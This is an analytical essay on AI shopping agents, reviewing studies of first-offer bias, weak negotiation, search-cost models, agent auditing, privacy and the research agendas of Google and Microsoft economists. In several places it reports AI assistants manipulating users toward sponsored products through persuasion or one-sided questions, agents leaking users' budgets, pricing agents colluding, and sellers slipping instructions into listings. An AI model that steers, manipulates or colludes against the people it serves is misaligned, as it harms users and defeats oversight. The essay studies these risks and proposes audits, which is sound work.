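The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Assistants accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, and put the range in their abstract as a finding about "all models". Their own figures don't quite support it:

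| Model | Chose the first offer | Chose the third offer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | Undefined |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | Undefined |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 6.7% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, contractors | 60% | 13.3% | 4.5 |

The paper itself gives the 4.5 for GPT-4.1, which is well below the bottom of the range. All of these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about fifteen purchases. With fifteen purchases, the highest possible ratio without dividing by zero is 14, so the source of the 30 is unclear.

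The bias itself is probably real. If GPT-4.1 had chosen at random among three offers, it would have had only about a 3% chance of taking the first at least nine times in fifteen, and the other models' results would have been far less likely. The team later gave different figures. In a talk about *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal said that 80% to 100% of agents took the first proposal, and team members wrote "up to 93%" in a 2026 post.

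It is less clear how much customers lose when the assistant takes the first offer. If the three offers came from identical businesses, as in the test of search results, the customer lost nothing, and a busy person would also take the first. Bansal said in the talk that a business gains more from answering fast than from offering a better deal. Establishing that would require making the late offer better, say by $2 and then by $4, to see how much better it must be before the assistant waits.

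*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example of how expensive the habit can be when the offers differ. The agent was the seller, with a list price of $34.99, and its three potential buyers opened between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained agent pursued only the buyer who opened at $10.50. That buyer could pay at most $25.40, while one of the others could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent treated the opening bids as uninformative and tried the list price on all three buyers.

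*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) ran a much larger test of listing order, with 28 models choosing among real New York hotels. Each model saw 3,600 choices twice, the second time with the options swapped. Five models, all small or old, chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. This result agrees with Microsoft's finding that position in a list mainly affects weak models. The test doesn't address the bigger problem, which is that a model able to compare two hotels on one page may still accept the first adequate offer without waiting for a second.

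### What the simulated customers leave out

Alice's needs are complete and exact, and a restaurant either meets them or doesn't. Real requests usually leave a lot open, and Kireyev found that models fill in the missing details with their own preferences. Given the same set of choices between two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. For a room at about $250, GPT-5.4 acted as if one more point in the review score were worth $107, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, acted as if it were worth $500. Neither is a mistake if the traveller never said how much reviews matter. Microsoft's formula can't measure these differences because it treats every restaurant that fits as equally good apart from its price.

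Real users also have to explain what they want, which takes time and doesn't always work. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and had an agent trade on their behalf. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Microsoft's assistants started out knowing what their users wanted, so its experiments couldn't show this kind of loss.

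The simulated market is also static, which Bansal and colleagues name as a limit of the study. Agents don't learn from bad purchases, leave reviews or go back to restaurants they liked. The evidence so far suggests that repeated dealings may do little to keep sellers honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used GPT-5.1 agents in markets for credence goods, such as car repairs, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer can't be sure even afterwards. When the agents met only once, sellers often set prices at which customers could expect to lose money, and trade largely broke down. When they met repeatedly, sellers lowered their prices and customers came back, but fraud was widespread, seemingly because customers looked mostly at the price. In comparable one-time experiments, people generally cooperated better than the agents did.

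Training might help. In one market in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a single seller can pose as several. The researchers trained a small model as a buyer, and it detected more than 87% of the fake identities. The number of fakes it faced rose from three to six or seven during training.

Microsoft's study used simple agents with no special training or tools for shopping. They ran a standard loop in which the model reasons about what to do, takes an action and reads the result. A company selling a shopping assistant could program it to collect three offers before paying, regardless of the model's own tendencies. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how these models behave by default than of how a well-built product would behave.

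### Mistakes and incentives

According to Bansal and colleagues, the customers' losses came from "agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives". Their market could not have shown a conflict of incentives between a customer and the customer's own assistant, because each assistant's only goal was its customer's utility and nobody paid it to prefer a particular restaurant. When Bansal spoke of "competing incentives" in the talk, he meant those between customers and businesses.

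The same behaviour could have other causes outside the simulation. In the earlier example of the flight to Lisbon, the traveller could have overpaid because the agent made a mistake, because its maker earned a commission, or because training had given it a goal of its own. Microsoft's market has no commissions, but the third cause is still possible because the models kept whatever habits their training had given them. An assistant that takes the first offer may be bad at comparing offers, or it may be able to compare them when something makes it do so but have learned to finish tasks quickly and agreeably, and the welfare figures would be the same in both cases.

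Some of the same researchers have since looked into this. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the 2026 post with the "up to 93%" figure, tests an assistant against one opponent whose interests conflict with its user's. In the shopping version, the buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, and the seller always opens above the buyer's maximum. The score is the buyer's share of the possible gains:

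score = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum).

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $80 gives the buyer a score of 0.5 and a price of $98 gives a score of 0.05. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1 nearly always closed the deal, but their scores were nearly always close to zero. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12.

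Newer models appear to perform very badly in this market, where only price matters. In the original market, an assistant would have looked nearly perfect if it accepted any suitable restaurant at an ordinary price.

Microsoft also scored the agents' process by comparing each step with what a simple, sensible negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of the shopping tasks. In roughly 90% of cases, the three newer models took reasonable steps but still got bad prices, which Microsoft interprets as a lack of ability rather than effort. They did better at scheduling meetings, where Gemini 3 Flash followed a sound process and got a good result in 90% of tasks.

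*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) objects that a language model plays the opponent in this test, so the scores depend partly on the choice of model. The opponent was always Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the buyers. It did badly against itself, so a cleverer opponent can't fully explain the buyers' poor results. The seller always made the first proposal, which may have helped it.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that developers reward assistants for being open, agreeable and helpful, which may lead an agent to reveal its user's private information and give in at the first sign of resistance. The researchers, four of whom had worked on the simulated market, trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation, including the shopping and scheduling tasks. As a buyer, it opened below its target price 3% of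 the time before training and 78% afterwards. The trained model's average score across the six was 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.625), GPT-5.1 (0.619) and GPT-5.2 (0.613).

The small model had practised these particular games and the large ones hadn't, so the comparison favours the small model. But if a model of that size can learn to open with a low bid, the large models are probably intelligent enough to do it too. "Mistake" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what they do, because they behave as their developers trained them to, in a situation where that is bad for the user. This is closer to the third explanation of the Lisbon flight than to a misread web page, although it doesn't require the model to want or hide anything.

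None of this work tests the effect of the commission, but the simulated market could be adapted fairly easily to do so. A researcher could tell the assistants that their maker earns a 10% commission from half of the restaurants, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many orders each half receives. Consumer welfare would be the wrong measure, because it doesn't fall when an assistant steers customers between two restaurants of equal quality and price.

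A maker might not need to tell the assistant about the commission. Suppose one company runs both the assistant and the marketplace, and delivers offers from paying restaurants one second before the others. An assistant that takes the first offer will send those restaurants most of the orders, and the company would have little reason to fix this. The assistant's instructions would still be to serve only the customer, so a researcher who examined only the assistant would conclude that it had made a mistake. Kireyev points out that a platform that controls the order of hotel listings has the same opportunity.

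## 2026: When better search by agents harms a market, and how users could check their agents

Many of the agents in the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built shopped badly. Even agents that shop well may not improve a market, because customers also learn about firms from what earlier customers found, and better shopping can change what they learn. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Agentic Markets*. They are eight of the nine researchers in Microsoft's Economics and Computation group. A version for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference is titled *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, and a longer one from November adds results about prices.

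### The search index

Their running example is a customer looking for a caterer. She can check some things in advance, such as whether the caterer offers a vegan menu, but she finds out others, such as whether the food is good, only by hiring the caterer. A caterer either passes or fails each check, and is worth nothing to her unless it passes them all. She knows the price from the start, and pays it even if the food is bad. A marketplace records the results of every inspection and purchase and shows them to the next customer, who uses them to estimate how likely each caterer is to pass.

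The customer's best strategy is to give each caterer a score, or index:

index = *V* × *Q* − *P* − *c*/*π*.

Here *V* is what a suitable caterer is worth to her, *Q* is the chance of passing the checks that only a purchase reveals, *P* is the price, *c* is the cost of an inspection and *π* is the chance of passing it. Suppose a suitable caterer is worth $100 to her, this one charges $40, and it has an 0.8 chance of passing the later checks. An inspection costs $5, and the caterer passes half the time. The index is

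80 − 40 − 5/0.5 = 30.

A customer who already had an offer worth $30 to her would be indifferent about inspecting this caterer. Inspecting would cost her $5 and give her a one-in-two chance of getting something worth $40 instead, which is $10 more, so her expected gain would equal the cost.

She should inspect caterers from highest index to lowest, hire the first one that passes, and ignore any with an index of zero or less. A second caterer might charge $30 but pass inspection only 20% of the time. Its index is 80 − 30 − 25 = 25, so she should inspect it second, even though it is cheaper.

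### How a good firm disappears

Suppose the first few customers have unusual requirements, and their failed inspections lower the estimated pass rate from 0.5 to 0.1. The index falls to 80 − 40 − 5/0.1 = −10. Customers like this one stop inspecting the caterer, so they never find out if the estimate is wrong. The market loses the caterer permanently once even the customers who value the service most stop inspecting. A customer who values a suitable caterer at $150 would still have an index of 120 − 40 − 50 = 30, and her inspection could begin to correct the estimate.

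Cheaper inspections would also bring the caterer back. If each inspection cost $2 instead of $5, the index would be 80 − 40 − 2/0.1 = 20, and learning would resume.

Suppose a suitable caterer is worth $100 to everyone, and the marketplace initially treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the cost is $5, customers give up after six failures in a row. If it is $2, they give up after eighteen. A caterer with a real pass rate of 50% has a 1 in 64 chance of starting with six failures, but only about a 1 in 260,000 chance of starting with eighteen.

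Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper search never hurts customers in the long run if prices are fixed. This isn't obvious, because cheaper search changes which caterers people inspect, and therefore what later customers know. The proof compares two markets that differ only in the cost of inspection:

1. For each caterer, write down in advance the results of its first inspection, its second and so on, and use the same list in both markets.
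2. After the same number of inspections, customers in both markets have the same estimates for that caterer, even if the inspections happened at different times.
3. With the same estimates, the index is higher where inspection is cheaper. So if customers eventually give up on a caterer in the cheaper market, they also give up on it in the other one.
4. The cheaper market therefore keeps every caterer that the other market keeps, and perhaps more. Its customers have at least as much choice and pay less to search.

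### More thorough inspections

Agents could also make inspections more thorough by finding out in advance what customers used to learn only after paying. This would help a single customer. If her agent could run the 0.8 check as part of the $5 inspection, the caterer would pass only 40% of the time but would never disappoint her after a purchase. The index would rise to 100 − 40 − 5/0.4 = 47.5.

How later customers fare depends on what the marketplace records. A caterer might fail an inspection because it has no vegan menu, which matters to a few people, or because it has no event insurance, which matters to many. If the marketplace records only that the caterer failed, later customers can't tell which reason applied. More thorough inspections also produce more failures.

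The researchers use an example with a single firm, stated here in dollars, to prove that this can leave customers worse off. The firm gives away a product that is worth $100 if it passes three checks, and an inspection costs $20. The product passes the first check 99% of the time if the firm is good and 1% of the time if it is bad. Customers think these are equally likely, but the firm is in fact good. They also know that the product passes the second check two-thirds of the time and the third check three-quarters of the time.

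The good firm fails 1% of the time if the inspection covers only the first check, and 34% of the time if it covers the first two. When the first customer reports a failure in the two-check inspection without saying which check the firm failed, the estimated pass rate drops from 33% to 17%, the index falls from 15 to about −40, and nobody inspects the firm again.

| What the inspection covers | What the marketplace records | Chance that customers keep using the good firm |
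|---|---|---|
| First check | Pass or fail | 99% |
| First two checks | Pass or fail overall | At most 66% |
| First two checks | The result of each check | 99% |

The last row comes from applying the same rules to the same firm. A customer who reports a failure on the second check also reveals that the firm passed the first, which is what the others needed to know. As long as the firm survives, each customer gains $29.50 on average, whichever version of the inspection they use. The product is free, so a thorough inspection doesn't save them from paying for a bad product.

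If prices are fixed and each check is recorded, more thorough inspections at the same cost never hurt in the long run. Customers see the firm's results up to its first failure whether a check happens before or after the purchase, so they learn the same amount from each visit. Checking earlier only saves them from bad purchases.

The single-firm example proves that harm is possible, but not that it is common. Lucier and colleagues also simulated markets with 15 firms, five checks and 5,000 customers. When all five checks came before the purchase, an average of 13.3 firms survived if the marketplace recorded each check, and 6.7 if it recorded only the overall result. Customers gained an average of 0.92 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, on a scale where a suitable product is worth between 0.5 and 2.

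But customers in the main simulation gained more from thorough inspections than from shallow ones, even when the marketplace recorded only overall results. Going from three checks to five reduced the number of surviving firms from 10.5 to 6.7, but the benefit of avoiding bad purchases evidently outweighed the loss of choice. In some variations of the simulation, gains didn't always rise with the number of checks. The simulations therefore support recording individual checks much more strongly than they support worrying about thorough agents.

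### When firms set their own prices

A caterer that customers have stopped inspecting can cut its price. With an estimated pass rate of 0.1 and a $5 inspection, any price below $30 makes the index positive again. If firms adjust their prices to demand like this, customers abandon a firm for good only when they wouldn't inspect it even at a price of zero. The market then keeps at least as many firms as it would at any fixed prices.

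Price-setting also creates a problem that better records can't solve. In another of the paper's examples, two identical firms sell to customers for whom a suitable product is worth between $100 and $110. Inspection is free, and everyone already knows the pass rates, so no firm disappears. Each firm passes the first check almost always, the second half the time and the third three-quarters of the time. Per customer, the results are:

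| What the inspection covers | Total value | Firms' revenue | What customers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | $39.38 | Almost nothing | $39.38 |
| First two checks | $59.06 | $37.50 | $21.56 |

When the inspection covers only the first check, almost every customer finds both firms acceptable, and competition drives the price close to zero. When it covers the second check too, half the customers find exactly one acceptable firm. Firms can then charge much more, because a customer who likes one of them often has no alternative. Total welfare rises by half, but consumer welfare falls by about 45%.

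Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper search still helps customers when firms set prices, but their proof covers only markets in which all the surviving firms are alike. Firms may earn less in total, because more of their rivals survive.

In *Subsidizing Sequential Search*, Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier (2026) study a different response, in which firms pay for customers' agents to inspect them. The platform sells firms tokens that cover the cost of an inspection, which the firms can give to the agents. If the caterer with the index of −10 paid $3 of the $5 cost, its index would rise to 20. A firm that pays for an inspection still has to pass it, so customers would probably gain more from this than from firms paying for a better rank. But the platform sets the price of the tokens, and in the model, the more it charges, the worse off consumers are.

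### Counts instead of conversations

Lucier and colleagues call a record of individual checks a "transcript", but the marketplace doesn't have to publish anyone's conversation. In their model, it needs to publish only how often each firm has passed and failed each check, for example that a caterer has met 40 requests for a vegan menu and failed to meet 12. They warn that these counts can still disclose sensitive information. If only one person has ever asked a small caterer for kosher food, an acquaintance might guess who it was.

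The model assumes that reports are honest and that each agent serves its customer, but real marketplaces couldn't rely on either assumption. A caterer could send agents to inspect its rivals and falsely report failures, and it would need only a few such reports against a new firm whose index was already low. The marketplace in the model also shares everything it records. The researchers leave open what a platform would do if it put revenue ahead of consumers.

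### From attention to preferences

In a broader July essay, *The Evolution of Digital Search*, five of the same researchers argue that agents will change what firms compete for (Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026). People can look at only a few links, so firms have competed to earn or buy a high rank on the page. An agent can examine far more options, and its user may see only the one it picks. Firms would then have to show the agent that their product fits its estimate of what the user wants. The researchers call this a "preference economy", in contrast to the attention economy.

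This makes it more important to know whether the agent is on the user's side. People who read search results themselves can compare sources and skip a bad link, but users who delegate the search may never see the alternatives, which is the principal-agent problem again. Rothschild and colleagues conclude that delegation will be hard to sustain if nobody can observe or audit whether agents serve their users, so measuring alignment is no longer just a way of comparing products. They also recognize that checks have to be rare, because users who inspected every decision would save no time by delegating.

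Their premise about trust has some support. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research which found that consumers were comfortable with advice from AI, but that most weren't ready to let an agent control their money. But advertisers have let Google's software bid for them for years, although they can't easily check whether it favours Google. People may delegate without good evidence that an agent is aligned with them if it is convenient and the results look acceptable. Delegation would then grow anyway, and users might never learn what they had lost.

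Firms also probably won't compete mainly by satisfying people's preferences, because they could pay to change them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a selection in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Of the people who used a search engine that moved these books up the results, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, so the chatbot's persuasion mattered much more than placement.

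Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not a statistically significant drop. This suggests that users can't be relied on to notice when an assistant is working for someone else. It doesn't show that they got worse books. The chatbot users were about as likely as the search users to keep their book when offered $1 instead, and only about 5 percentage points less likely once they learned what had happened.

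Even a faithful agent might not leave consumers better off, because sellers adjust their prices in response. In the model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), using an agent can raise or lower consumers' total gains. When eye-catching features distort people's choices more, sellers charge less if people shop for themselves, so using an agent has a smaller advantage.

Rothschild and colleagues propose reliable signals of quality, systems for evaluating agents continuously, and indexes that would let people find and verify agents. They want designers to treat transparency and auditability as requirements from the start. But they list the research problems as questions, such as how to make sure that decisions "faithfully reflect user preferences", and give no method for answering them. The essay doesn't say what an auditor would measure, who would appoint the auditor, or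 which records a company would have to hand over.

### What an audit could find

Users could start by checking the log of what the agent did. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that certified agents keep records of what the user authorized, what the agent accessed and when, and what the user confirmed. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Microsoft AI, built a test market for *Agentic Commerce World* that checks whether each action is valid before carrying it out, and records the action. Records like these would show that an agent spent $300 when its limit was $250. They are less useful for judging whether it chose well within the limit.

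*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example of what may not appear in a log. One pair of headphones costs $103 and scores 4 out of 10 for comfort, 6 for battery life and 9 for a third feature. A second pair costs $114 and scores 10, 6 and 4 on the same features. The assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life. The user truthfully says yes, and the assistant recommends the second pair.

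This is good advice for a user who cares most about comfort, but the first pair would be much better for a user who cares most about the feature the assistant never mentioned. The conversation is identical in both cases, so an auditor with only the log couldn't tell whether the advice was good.

A company could exploit this without paying for a higher rank or telling the recommending model about a sponsor. In 40 simulated cases, Li instructed a language model to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's. A separate model, which wasn't told about the sponsor, then recommended the sponsored product 70% of the time, compared with 40% after neutral questions. When Li instead told the first model that the platform would benefit from a sale, but instructed it to stay helpful, none of the recommendations changed. The experiment was small, used invented products and users, and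 doesn't show that any shopping assistant does this.

A log can still help if the auditor checks what the agent failed to ask about, as well as whether its answer fits the conversation. Li had another AI model review 20 of the one-sided conversations. The model rated every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, but in every case it also noted that the agent's question left out an important trade-off.

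Auditors could also pose as customers and see what the agent buys. They would fix their preferences in advance, so they would know the right answer, as Li did. This would test how the agent treats customers in general, not whether it served a particular user well, and it works only if the company can't recognize the auditors. It would also take many attempts, because chatbots often recommend different products when someone repeats a request, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out. The study also argues that auditors should use the same web pages as consumers, not the separate interface that companies provide for software developers.

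*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists further options, including cryptographic proofs and agreement among several independent checkers, but acknowledges that verification can fail. A proof could show that nobody had altered the log of the headphone conversation, but the log would be just as ambiguous. Checking gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. If a travel agent delegates the hotel booking, the user has to check both the travel agent's own work and whether it properly verified the booking.

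The law gives companies some reason to do this work. In March, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance saying that consumer law applies to what a business's AI agents do just as it does to what people do, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). Breaches can lead to fines, but only if a regulator finds them.

### Privacy and market power

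Detailed logs would also be valuable to sellers. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers, each intended to have a specific maximum price between $50 and $500. The shopping agent received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, but was not given a budget. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay. When the intended maximum rose by $100, the estimate rose by $100 on average.

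Removing occupations, possessions and other personal details from the conversations made little difference. Estimates still rose by $93 for every $100 increase in the customer's limit, because the agent's questions and the way it weighed prices revealed what the customer would pay. Agents given a secret budget but no description of a customer revealed much less, and estimates of their limits rose by only $21 per $100. Real customers' limits are probably harder to estimate, since the researchers chose how much each customer would pay and a language model may share their assumptions about what a consultant spends, but deleting names from a log is clearly not enough to protect the people in it.

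So a marketplace that wants to help later customers should publish counts and keep conversations private. Auditing is harder to reconcile with privacy, because counts can't show whether an agent served a particular customer. The user could keep the full log and hand it over only in a dispute. *Paying to Know* (2026) similarly says that users should hold the profile an agent builds of them, and be able to inspect and move it. *Delegation Rights* asks for both reliable logs and limits on how long companies keep data, which will sometimes conflict. Companies may also not honour such limits. *PromptPET* (2026) notes that they may keep conversations for safety reviews even after a user deletes them, or share data with other services.

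Records of inspections could also strengthen the largest marketplaces. A company that has seen millions of inspections knows which firms pass which checks, while a new competitor has to guess and will lose more good firms by mistake. Lucier and colleagues avoid this problem by studying a single marketplace that shares its history with everyone. Companies that own both the marketplace and the agent have less reason to share. Amazon already blocks outside shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* warns that most users of a platform's own agent would find it helpful without realizing that its choices were limited from the start.

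Regulators could require large marketplaces to share their counts with competing agents. This would be less intrusive than sharing conversations, and in the model it would give a new agent's customers everything they need to estimate pass rates. The rule would also have to cover access to the marketplace, because an agent that can't enter can't use those estimates to buy anything there.

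## 2023–2026: Which alignment questions the groups chose, and how far business explains the choice

Aranyak Mehta of Google Research and Brendan Lucier of Microsoft Research are both auction theorists. Counting a preprint and its published version as one paper, dblp lists 20 papers by Mehta from 2023 to October 2025 and 21 by Lucier from 2023 to November 2025. Five of Mehta's and four of Lucier's are mainly about language models or the agents built on them. Three of these papers, all by Mehta, are about selling ads in generated text.

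One would expect this of an advertising company and a software company, but nine papers is a small sample. If the three ad papers were placed at random among the nine, all three would be among Mehta's five about 12% of the time. Mehta's other two papers aren't about ad auctions. *Conditional Language Policy* trains a single model that can balance several goals differently each time someone uses it, and *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* tries to give the sources behind a summary a reason to be accurate.

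### Sixteen papers by question

A wider count covers sixteen works from 2023 to 2026 that are mainly about language models or agents. Each has at least one author from Microsoft's Economics and Computation group or from the auction researchers at Google Research. The Google researchers have no member list, so they are identified by what they work on. Each work is counted once, under its main question, even if it has several versions.

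| Main question | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| How to combine several parties' preferences in one text or model | 3 | 0 |
| Where to put separate ads in an answer, and what to charge | 3 | 0 |
| Whether agents serve the people who delegate to them, and what delegation does to markets | 1 | 6 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict between agents, including bargaining | 1 | 0 |
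| Collusion between agents | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive goals that come out of training | 0 | 0 |
| Human oversight | 0 | 0 |

Google's first row lists the token auction, the auction for space in a summary, and *Conditional Language Policy*. The second lists the auctions for retrieved ads and for positions in an answer, plus Mehta's *Ads in Conversations*. These three are ordinary ad auctions in a new setting and hardly count as alignment research. Microsoft's six papers on delegation run from *Generative AI as Economic Agents* to the July 2026 essay on search, and include the simulated market.

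Google and Microsoft differ fairly clearly in emphasis. Five of Google's nine papers are about selling advertisers influence over a text or space in it, and none of Microsoft's seven is. If the 16 papers were split at random into groups of nine and seven, all five would fall in Google's group only about 3% of the time. That figure exaggerates the evidence, though, because the same few people wrote many of the papers.

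The zeros at the bottom of the table are much weaker evidence. Even if a tenth of the two groups' papers were about collusion, a random sample of sixteen would contain none about 19% of the time, and this sample isn't random because it draws heavily on a few researchers' lists. Google Research's *Publications* has 370 entries in one subject list. Sorting papers by main question also hides their secondary topics. Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation in the simulated market, and Rothschild and colleagues call for audits of agents and name collusion among the problems that need research. The count is therefore evidence that the groups favoured different questions, but not that either avoided a subject.

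### The comparison with a list of multi-agent risks

A report by 44 researchers gives an outside standard for what the groups might have studied. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways that groups of AI agents can fail into three:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two assistants working for one family each book a hotel for the same night.
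- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when an assistant and a hotel's agent haggle until someone else takes the room.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as when the agents of two competing hotels keep their prices high.

They add seven conditions that make such failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency (a group of agents showing goals or abilities that no member has) and weak security.

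Microsoft's simulated market fits this list in two places, since it dealt with what buyers don't know about sellers and with sellers who slip instructions into their descriptions. Google's paper on bargaining relates to conflict. In it, language models negotiated over a price and, with very light prompting, matched the broad predictions of economic theory, according to Google Research. The results of Microsoft's later negotiation tests were less favorable to the models.

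But the three failures mostly leave out the questions that the two groups liked best. An assistant can act against its user's interests, or have to serve people with different values, even when it is the only agent. Hammond and colleagues cover only risks that are new, or much harder, when there are many agents. They mention the problem of serving people with different values under ethics, in a short list of implications. A low score on their list is therefore partly due to its scope.

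The three failures also differ in who has a reason to fix them. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, while conflict and collusion follow from the agents' goals. Nobody profits from a double booking, so a company that sells agents will work on preventing it without prompting from safety researchers. The agents' owners have less reason to prevent collusion, because they profit from it.

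Suppose two sellers have a product that costs them $1, and they split 100 customers a day at a price of $2. Each earns $50. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it gets all the customers and earns $90, but the next day its rival drops to $1 and neither earns anything again. Let *δ* be how much a seller values a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today. Keeping the high price is better when

50/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 90, or *δ* ≥ 4/9.

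Sellers who set prices every day value a dollar tomorrow almost as much as a dollar today, so this condition is easy to meet, and they don't need to communicate.

Google has a good reason to study collusion among bidders in ad auctions, because Google is the victim. One paper on Google Research's list studies how to discover secret coalitions among the participants in a market. In the earlier example of a second-price auction, Ana bids 10 and Ben bids 7, so Ana wins and pays 7. Lowering his bid gains Ben nothing if he is on his own, but if he shares profits with Ana, lowering it to zero saves the pair 7. An auctioneer who can find out whether Ben would like to lower his bid therefore learns whether he is Ana's partner. The paper proves that an auctioneer can identify all the coalitions by running second-price auctions with a separate minimum price for each bidder. The number of rounds needed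 is proportional to *c* log *n*, where *n* is the number of bidders and *c* is the size of the largest coalition.

The paper isn't about language models, so it isn't in the count. But it suggests a more precise version of the revenue explanation, in which Google would study collusion among bidders, which would cost Google money, before collusion among shops, which would cost their customers money.

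### Revenue

In 2018, years before ChatGPT, Google filed a patent on using AI assistants as an advertising medium, according to Search Engine Land. It began placing ads in the AI-written summaries in its search results in 2024. In 2025 it published Agent2Agent, a standard for how agents communicate with each other, and the Agent Payments Protocol, for how they pay. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023, and added a checkout to it in January 2026. It also sells other companies tools for building agents on its cloud service, Azure.

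Revenue explains Google's ad papers well, but Microsoft's choices less well. Microsoft also sells ads in a chatbot, and its economists had already written about ad auctions. Three of Lucier's other papers from 2023 and 2024 are about bidding under budgets. If selling a product were enough to make a company's theorists write about it, Microsoft should have had at least one paper on how to auction ads in Copilot's answers. Ads may matter less to Microsoft, and agents running on Azure may matter more, but choosing the product after seeing the papers is a weak test of the revenue explanation.

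A cruder version, in which the company's theorists leave out whatever might embarrass it, fails on two papers from Google.

*Controlling the Conversation* (2026), by Banchio, Liu and Perlroth and listed by Google Research, studies an assistant with a private objective that guides a user by asking questions. Each question splits the remaining options into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value. Suppose a traveller values hotel A at 10, hotel B at 8 and hotel C at 0, and the assistant's maker earns a commission only from B. The assistant asks whether the traveller would prefer the old town, where A and C are, or the riverside, where B is. The old town averages 5 and the riverside 8, so the traveller chooses the riverside and books B, although the assistant has neither lied nor recommended anything.

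In the paper the assistant doesn't know the user's values beforehand. Banchio and his co-authors find the randomized strategy that keeps the platform closest to what it could have earned if it had known everything. With *n* options the shortfall is at most 1/(*n* − 1), and the strategy amounts to suggesting one option after another until the user accepts. The strategy is designed to benefit the platform, but the paper shows people at a company that makes assistants openly describing the conflict between an assistant's maker and its user. An auditor could use the same model to decide which questions look suspicious.

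The second is *Auctions without commitment in the autobidding world* (2023), by Mehta and Perlroth, with an abstract in Google Research's *Aranyak Mehta*. Many advertisers tell their autobidder to get as many sales as possible at a target average cost, although in textbook theory an advertiser who wants profit should state the most that one more sale is worth. Mehta and Perlroth argue that advertisers may not trust the auctioneer to keep to its own rules. If an advertiser values a sale at $10 and says so, an auctioneer who sees the bid can raise the minimum price almost to $10. If the advertiser sets a target of $6 instead, the auctioneer can't collect more than $6 a sale on average, whatever minimum it picks. They prove that an advertiser who expects the rules to change earns more with the target.

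An untrustworthy auctioneer was a realistic possibility after Google's Bernanke program, in which the company did not tell publishers how it handled bids. The paper names no company as the untrustworthy auctioneer, and it also finds that under some conditions the auctioneer earns more when advertisers use targets. The topic may still have been legally sensitive for Google.

### Does Microsoft have more reason to like open markets?

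Microsoft's economists have argued since 2025 that any assistant should be able to deal with any business. Rothschild and colleagues add that agents could disrupt search advertising, "a core monetization channel" of the old system. They argue that this system's reliance on advertising, along with centralized data and switching costs, has given a few platforms most of the control over what people find.

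A cynic would explain Microsoft's choice by its business interests. Microsoft sells fewer search ads than Google, so it would lose less if agents replaced the page of links, and it could sell computing to whoever builds the agents. An open market would also help Microsoft's assistant reach businesses that now depend on Google.

This hypothesis is reasonable and fits the papers, but so does the more ordinary explanation that economists like competition. Stocker and Lehr (2025), who work at a German research institute and MIT, make much the same forecast in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. They expect agents to weaken any business that sells human attention, because software will do the browsing. They also expect advertisers to pay AI developers for influence over the agents, becoming "shadow principals" whom the user never sees. Rothschild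 and colleagues similarly allow that advertising may survive as influence on the agent's decisions.

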